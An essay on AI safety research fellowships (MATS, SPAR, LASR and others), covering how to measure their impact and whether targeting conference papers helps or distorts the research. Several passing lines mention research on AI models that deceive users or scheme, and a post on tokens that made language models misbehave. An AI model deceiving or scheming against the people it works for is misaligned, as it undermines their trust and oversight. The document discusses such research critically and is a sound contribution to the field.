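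Pooling the seven programs can't show which of them work. If four-month programs helped a lot and part-time ones barely did, the average could misrepresent both.

The worst outcome would be a small study that people misread. With 50 people in each group and the same rates of 60% and 45%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +34 percentage points. Those data would be consistent with anything from slight harm to a very large benefit, but someone summarizing them carelessly would report no significant effect, and a funder might conclude that the program doesn't work. Reporting the whole interval would prevent this, and so would deciding beforehand how large an effect has to be to justify the program's cost.

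### Rare successes and the case against waiting

Another objection to the near-miss design is that it studies the wrong people. One commenter on the audit suggested that one person in a cohort of 60 might account for half of the cohort's impact. Someone who had worked with ML4Good thought its best three participants often achieved more than the other 12 together, and that organizers ran the program mainly for those three. Such people would have got in easily, so no near-miss applicant resembles them.

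The auditor replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a program may make the most difference for marginal applicants. Either group could benefit more. A brilliant physicist with three job offers doesn't need MATS, but one who knows nobody in the field might gain more from a good mentor than a marginal applicant would. The near-miss design can't tell these cases apart.

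How much this matters depends on the outcome. If the outcome is whether someone published a paper, each person counts once, so rare successes can't dominate the result. They can dominate citation counts. MATS's 215 publications average about 79 citations each, but a few very popular papers could account for most of the total. Kidd also pointed to organizations that alumni founded. Marius Hobbhahn has said that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. He is well placed to know, although founders tend to speak well of programs that supported them. Individual histories like his are probably the best evidence available for outcomes that happen once or twice in a cohort.

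The marginal effect may still be the more useful number for a funder, because programs are growing quickly and the immediate decision is often whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60. A near-miss study provides direct evidence for that decision, but little evidence about whether the first 60 places were worth funding.

Random selection would give stronger evidence than a cutoff, and several commenters argued for a lottery among the best applicants. Besides his concerns about mentors, Kidd objected that every cohort matters if very powerful AI is only a few years away, and that MATS's most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear.

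This is a reasonable argument against randomizing a whole cohort but a weak one against looking up old applicants, which the auditor pointed out requires no change to any cohort. The 18 months have already passed for people who applied in 2024. MATS could also run a much smaller lottery by asking each mentor whether they have a preference between two people at the end of their list, and tossing a coin only if they don't.

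Kidd also argued that MATS mainly tries to get people into safety careers faster, so it needn't be the only reason they get there. Acceleration is a real benefit, but the difference it makes has to shrink over time. If MATS brings every fellow's first paper forward by a year, the gap with near-miss applicants might be 30 points after 18 months and close to zero after five years. A study that checked only once could report a large effect or none, depending on the date. Checking after one, two and four years would show whether the program leads to additional papers or makes the same papers appear sooner.

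### The same project with a different fellow

Even a perfect study of applicants would leave open whether a program increases the total number of papers. At SPAR, a mentor writes the project before anyone applies, so if the mentor rejects one applicant and takes another, the paper may still appear with a different name on it. If it does, the near-miss comparison correctly finds that admission helped the mentee publish, but the total number of papers is the same.

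The program adds a paper only if the mentor would not have completed the project without it. A doctoral student with a promising idea might have written the paper alone or with an undergraduate's help, whereas a busy researcher at an AI company with a list of ideas and no staff might never have started. There is little reason to think fellows' papers simply displace other people's, because the three conferences have kept their acceptance rates fairly steady while growing from about 2,700 accepted papers in 2019 to more than 12,000 in 2025.

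Programs could investigate whether they cause papers by looking at mentors they turned down. MATS accepted only 27% of its prospective mentors for winter 2026. SPAR also screens written project proposals, which are even more useful here because each describes a specific paper that might have been written. A researcher could check how many of the narrowly rejected proposals had become papers anyway two years later. If most had, the programs would mainly be helping fellows' careers, not increasing the amount of published research.

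Programs also share some of the credit. Holton regards MATS as a next step for many people who start at AI Safety Camp, and agrees that this rules out a clean comparison of what each program spends per researcher. Suppose a fellow publishes after attending both, and would not have published without both. Each program can truthfully say that the paper would not exist without it. A funder who added up their claims would count two papers, and one who divided each program's budget by its papers would conclude that the field produces papers at half their real cost.

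## Does aiming at a conference paper help or harm the research?

Aiming for a conference may change which questions fellows study as well as how many papers they produce. No study appears to have compared fellows who aimed for a conference with similar fellows who didn't, so the debate rests mostly on the opinions of mentors, employers and researchers, and on a few well-known cases.

### Finishing the work and having outsiders check it

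LASR Labs requires a paper from every team to help its participants' careers. It wants them to leave with "a published result and evidence that you can do research". It contrasts its approach with programs built around individual mentorship or open-ended exploration, and recommends its program to people who like "group accountability". Disappointing three teammates who need your results is probably harder than postponing a task nobody else depends on.

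Without a required paper, fellows can spend months on research and have little to show for it. Many fellows in the 2024 extension told MATS that the extension was often the only time they produced work an outsider could read and judge. A paper requirement in the main program would have led them to produce such work sooner, though some would have needed an easier question.

LASR also accepts preprints, so its reasons support finishing a paper more than submitting it to a conference. A conference adds a deadline the program can't move and reviewers who don't know the authors.

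David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, thinks safety researchers need those outsiders. In *Publish or perish*, Krueger (2023) described asking researchers outside academia why they didn't submit to machine learning venues. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy to learn. He replied that publishing would reach people they had never met, some with useful expertise. He also suggested, in what he called a cynical view, that not publishing is "a really good way to create a moat around your research". One commenter found it more plausible that people exaggerate the downsides because academic writing is boring. That seems right, but it doesn't affect Krueger's point about reaching strangers.

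Another commenter, who writes for both journals and forums, warned that some apparent progress duplicates work the author has never heard of, and that reviewers would quickly reject it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports a similar complaint by language-processing researchers that newcomers to interpretability tend to "reinvent" existing methods. Cohort projects are especially prone to this because a fellow with twelve weeks reads only a few key papers. A reviewer from a neighboring field may recognize a reinvented method immediately.

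Outside reviewers are also less likely to share a cohort's assumptions. Transformer describes a paper in which critics compared research on scheming AI systems with the ape language studies of 50 years ago. They attributed the failures of those studies partly to researchers seeing what they hoped to see, and noted that a small, close-knit group had written most of the claims about scheming. A fellow's mentor and office neighbors may well belong to that group, so internal review is a weaker check on this kind of mistake.

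Conference reviews vary a lot in quality, though. According to Transformer, overworked academics increasingly use ChatGPT to do their reviewing, and ICML has condemned the practice. Nanda warns in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* that "many published papers are basically false or wildly misleading". Reviewers seldom rerun experiments, so they are probably better at spotting a missing baseline than a bug, and a team still has to check its own results.

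### How much employers care about papers

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what they look for. It concluded that having worked with a candidate, or trusting someone who has, is much better evidence than interviews, credentials "or even publications". Senior researchers have little time to supervise, so their organizations can't take on someone who needs constant help. MATS benefits from this conclusion because its mentors provide such references. The report, which MATS describes as a synthesis of impressions, gives no figures for how many interviewees held each view.

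80,000 Hours' *Survey results* summarizes advice from 38 leaders of organizations working on advanced AI, who strongly recommended making work public through projects, blog posts, comments, videos and useful tools. The summary doesn't mention conference papers, but it covers policy and operations jobs as well as research. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that employers want a strong track record, from either years of experience or "a few impressive projects". A conference paper would presumably count as such a project, and widely used software might too.

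Fellows seem to care more about publications than employers say they do. Most of MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort saw their publication record as an obstacle, and they may have overestimated its importance. But employers may still rely on publications when they sort through hundreds of CVs, even if they value other evidence more once they know a candidate.

A MATS mentor who commented on *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* found a ten-hour work task far more informative than a CV, and accepted many candidates who looked "mediocre on paper". Such a task is a much quicker way to judge ability than a first paper, which takes 160 hours to write. But few employers will set a long task for every applicant, and a paper may help someone get selected for one.

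Papers are probably most valuable to fellows whose mentors aren't well known. A SPAR mentee supervised by a graduate student may not have a reference that a hiring manager at Anthropic recognizes, but the manager will know what an acceptance at NeurIPS means. A fellow whose mentor already works on the hiring team needs a paper much less. An employer can't tell from a four-author paper who had the ideas, so even a published fellow benefits from a detailed reference.

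### Choosing questions that will produce a paper

Nanda thinks reviewers put too much weight on novelty, which encourages "ambitious but shaky claims over simple and rigorous insights". He considers a large replication of a doubtful result, or a careful negative result, a real contribution, but has found that many reviewers don't. This is a particular problem in safety research. If one team reports that a model deceives its users, a second team that tests the claim properly may help developers more than one that reports another surprising behavior.

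A short deadline creates the opposite temptation, to choose a small extension that will almost certainly work. Nanda advises beginners to pick projects with an obvious story, such as a method that beats the best existing one on a particular task. That is good training, but a cohort that took on only projects like these could neglect the harder questions.

He tries to do the most scientifically valuable work he can, then makes it acceptable to reviewers at the end. He admits that he is in a fortunate position and that other people face "real career incentives around getting published". A fellow with no papers takes a bigger risk than he does by ignoring reviewers' preferences until week ten.

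Reviewers do not seem hostile to safety research. According to *You should go to ML conferences*, about a third of the best-paper awards at one ICML went to work relevant to safety or alignment. But a reviewer can reward a clever safety paper without asking whether it addresses a serious risk, so the awards don't show that conferences favor the most important work.

In 2025, commenters on Ryan Kidd's essay *AI safety undervalues founders* argued about MATS's priorities. Kidd had argued in the essay that the field should give more status to people who start organizations. In the comments, he said that MATS's bar had risen with every program. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought that the quality of participants had clearly fallen, and claimed that half of them "couldn't really tell you why AI might be an existential risk".

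Kidd disputed this and pointed to rising mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores. He agreed that fellows probably spend more time on experiments and less on strategy documents than they did three years earlier, and considered that a good thing. Someone who had attended both an early and a recent cohort remembered more very impressive people in the early one, but also more very incompetent ones. They had met some recent fellows with no particular concern about existential risk, but thought most were very concerned. Habryka's "half" therefore looks too high, though nobody in the exchange had systematic data.

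A commenter called Jeremy went further and accused MATS of dropping nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems of alignment in favor of others with "useless but easy problems". Kidd replied that the complaint was about two mentors, both of whom he thought did important research. He called the decision tough and said a selection committee that included experts in their field had informed it. Jeremy soon described his own comment as low-effort criticism without an argument. He later praised MATS as exceptionally well run, but still believed that most of the field, including MATS, was choosing the wrong problems.

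Conferences don't fully explain what these critics dislike. MATS treats mentors as its main client, and many mentors want fellows who can run experiments quickly. Those mentors would probably choose similar people if NeurIPS didn't exist. Funders also influence which topics are popular. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributed the recent interest in one branch of interpretability to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers", according to Transformer.

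One MATS mentor in the same discussion linked the problem more directly to publishing, writing that even when mentors want fellows to spend their time thinking, "the scholars' careers will benefit most from legible projects". The mentor had spent a three-month internship in 2017 mostly thinking about AI safety, produced only some blog posts, and believed this led to deeper work later. For a recent cohort, the mentor chose fellows who seemed happy to do the same. This may suit a few people with savings or secure prospects, but it is a lot to ask of someone who needs a job in twelve weeks.

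### Theory takes longer

MATS has a separate theory track for work in mathematics and philosophy, including agent foundations, which studies what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions. It tells applicants that "theory outputs typically have longer time horizons than empirical ones" and expects many fellows to keep refining their results after the program. Fellows must produce something concrete by the end of the program, but it can be a technical report, a conceptual write-up or a formal result instead of a paper.

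Theoretical research is poorly suited to a short program because finding the right definitions can be most of the work. In one stream, on when people can justifiably trust an AI system, the mentor aims to agree on a topic with each fellow by the second week, which leaves about eight of the autumn program's ten weeks. An experimenter who gets stuck can often test a smaller claim on a smaller model, but a theorist who gets stuck may have a promising definition and no theorem, which would give a reviewer little to assess.

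The conferences do accept theory papers, such as the AI Safety Camp paper on Newcomblike environments. But a fellow can't wait almost four years for a publication before finding a job, so the fellow bears most of the harm from a slow project. If a program judged everyone by papers accepted within 18 months, mathematicians would have good reason to switch to experiments.

### The cost of waiting and writing

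Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". That delay is a serious drawback if a paper warns about a flaw in a model that millions of people are using, because the developer may have replaced the model by the time NeurIPS decides.

Posting a preprint first solves most of this problem. Adam Gleave, the founder of FAR.AI, said in the same article that researchers have usually already seen a conference's big papers on Twitter. They can act on a result before reviewers approve it, but they then have to judge its quality themselves.

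Writing a paper takes time even if it is only posted as a preprint. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said someone who expects human-level AI within two years might reason, "We can't be standing around writing." A commenter on *Publish or perish* estimated that for some people and projects, getting results into a conference would halve real progress, or reduce it further if it changed which question they chose.

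Halving seems too pessimistic for a typical cohort project if the research question stays the same. Writing takes about a third of a twelve-week program, but a good preprint also needs most of that time, including time for experiments that fill gaps in the argument. Submitting to a conference might add a week for formatting and another for answering reviews. Halving is more plausible if the project would otherwise have ended in a two-page note, or if the team had to abandon a better question.

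Another commenter replied that researchers who consider only how publishing affects them will publish too little, because most of the benefit goes to other people. The critic answered that academics already get jobs, grants and status for publishing, so they often publish too much. Both may be right, but about different people. An established researcher with a secure grant gains little from another conference paper, while a fellow looking for a first job has a strong personal reason to write one. Programs therefore have more reason to worry that fellows will chase papers than that they will refuse to write them.

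### Did influential work need a conference?

Some of the best-known work from these programs had an effect before a conference accepted it. The work on steering Llama 2 was public for months before it won awards at ACL. Other researchers reproduced subliminal learning within a year, and the gradient routing team was building on its method while resubmitting the paper.

Forum posts can also attract a lot of attention. LessWrong's *MATS Program* page, which collects posts connected with MATS, lists "SolidGoldMagikarp", a February 2023 post about strange words that made language models misbehave. It had 675 points from readers' votes and 208 comments. A post the next month about a neural network that solved mazes had 334 points. But those votes came from the forum's own readers, so we can't tell from them whether the posts reached the outside experts Krueger had in mind.

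Conference publication doesn't guarantee careful readers either. A researcher who works on neuroscience and alignment commented on *Publish or perish* that people with peer-reviewed papers sometimes say nobody outside their own circle and the referees had read the work in detail before. The researcher had reached neuroscientists by other means and thought papers would have reached far fewer for the same effort. Krueger's supporters replied that most people are much less proactive.

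These examples suggest that conferences often matter more for recognition than for getting the first readers. But they are all remembered successes, so they don't show how many good forum posts went unread. A better test would be to take every output from several old cohorts, group the outputs by topic and mentor, and count how often people outside the program used each one within three years. Even this test would overstate the venue's effect on influence, because teams tend to submit their strongest work to conferences.

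### Other targets a program could set

The options below differ in who checks the work and how soon an employer can see it. The entries in the last column are rough judgments.

| Output | Who checks it | When it is ready | Value to an employer who doesn't know the mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main-track paper | Anonymous reviewers | 82 to 141 days after submission | High |
| Preprint | Co-authors, then any reader | Within days | Moderate |
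| Forum post | Commenters | The same day | Moderate within AI safety, low elsewhere |
| Poster or talk | People at the event | By the end of the program | Low |
| Internal report | Program reviewers | By the end of the program | Low |
| Structured mentor evaluation | Nobody, unless the program compares mentors | By the end of the program | Low to moderate |

Posting a preprint and then submitting it suits most finished experiments. The commenter who defended peer review also supported this approach, and suggested that authors could submit for feedback and decide after the reviews whether to continue. Fellows would get some outside criticism without committing to months of revisions. But if many teams submitted papers they never meant to finish, they would waste volunteer reviewers' time.

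Letting each project choose its output would most help theory fellows, policy fellows, and teams that build tools. But a struggling team might switch from a paper to a blog post because a post is easier. A program could limit this by asking fellows to choose midway through, when MATS fellows already write a research plan, and by requiring a reason for any later change. For instance, a theorist could commit to a precise definition and two worked examples, and an experimenter to a preprint with three baselines.

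A program can also set a deadline by holding its own event. MATS (2026) held a symposium for its winter cohort at which all 87 fellows contributed to a poster session. A poster takes a few days to make, and its author has to explain the result to people who can ask awkward questions. Making one gives fellows a reason to organize their findings without making them choose a question that NeurIPS reviewers will like. But employers who weren't there will learn little from the posters unless the program puts them online, as MATS did.

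Judging fellows on an internal report would protect exploratory and confidential work, but program reviewers may be poor judges. Their scores for MATS research plans barely predicted who later published. Reviewers may judge a final report more accurately than a plan because it contains results, but a program should test that before using reports to decide who gets an extension.

Employers who spoke to MATS suggested a standard evaluation in which mentors would rate each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would describe the individual fellow, which a co-authored paper can't do. But mentors like their fellows and want them to find jobs, so they may rate everyone highly. MATS could publish each mentor's average rating so employers could see whether an eight out of ten was unusual for that mentor. The same employers warned that three months is often too short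 to tell an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision, and a standard evaluation wouldn't fix that.

Some of them preferred a four-week work trial purely for hiring. They thought it would let organizations assess four or five times as many candidates but produce less research. A trial would work well for a fellow who only wants a job at a particular organization, but it would be a poor replacement for a fellowship at a program that also exists to produce research. Nobody outside the hiring organization would learn much from it.

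A larger reform would change the conferences themselves. In *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning*, Yoshua Bengio proposed that authors first submit to a journal with fast reviews, and that conferences then choose papers to present from those the journal had accepted. He argued that preprints already spread results quickly, so conferences could concentrate on highlighting good work, even if it was a year or two old. Under this system, a cohort could submit whenever its program ended, and a slow theory project would lose nothing by missing a May deadline. Programs would have to set their own deadlines, though, because the journal wouldn't have any.
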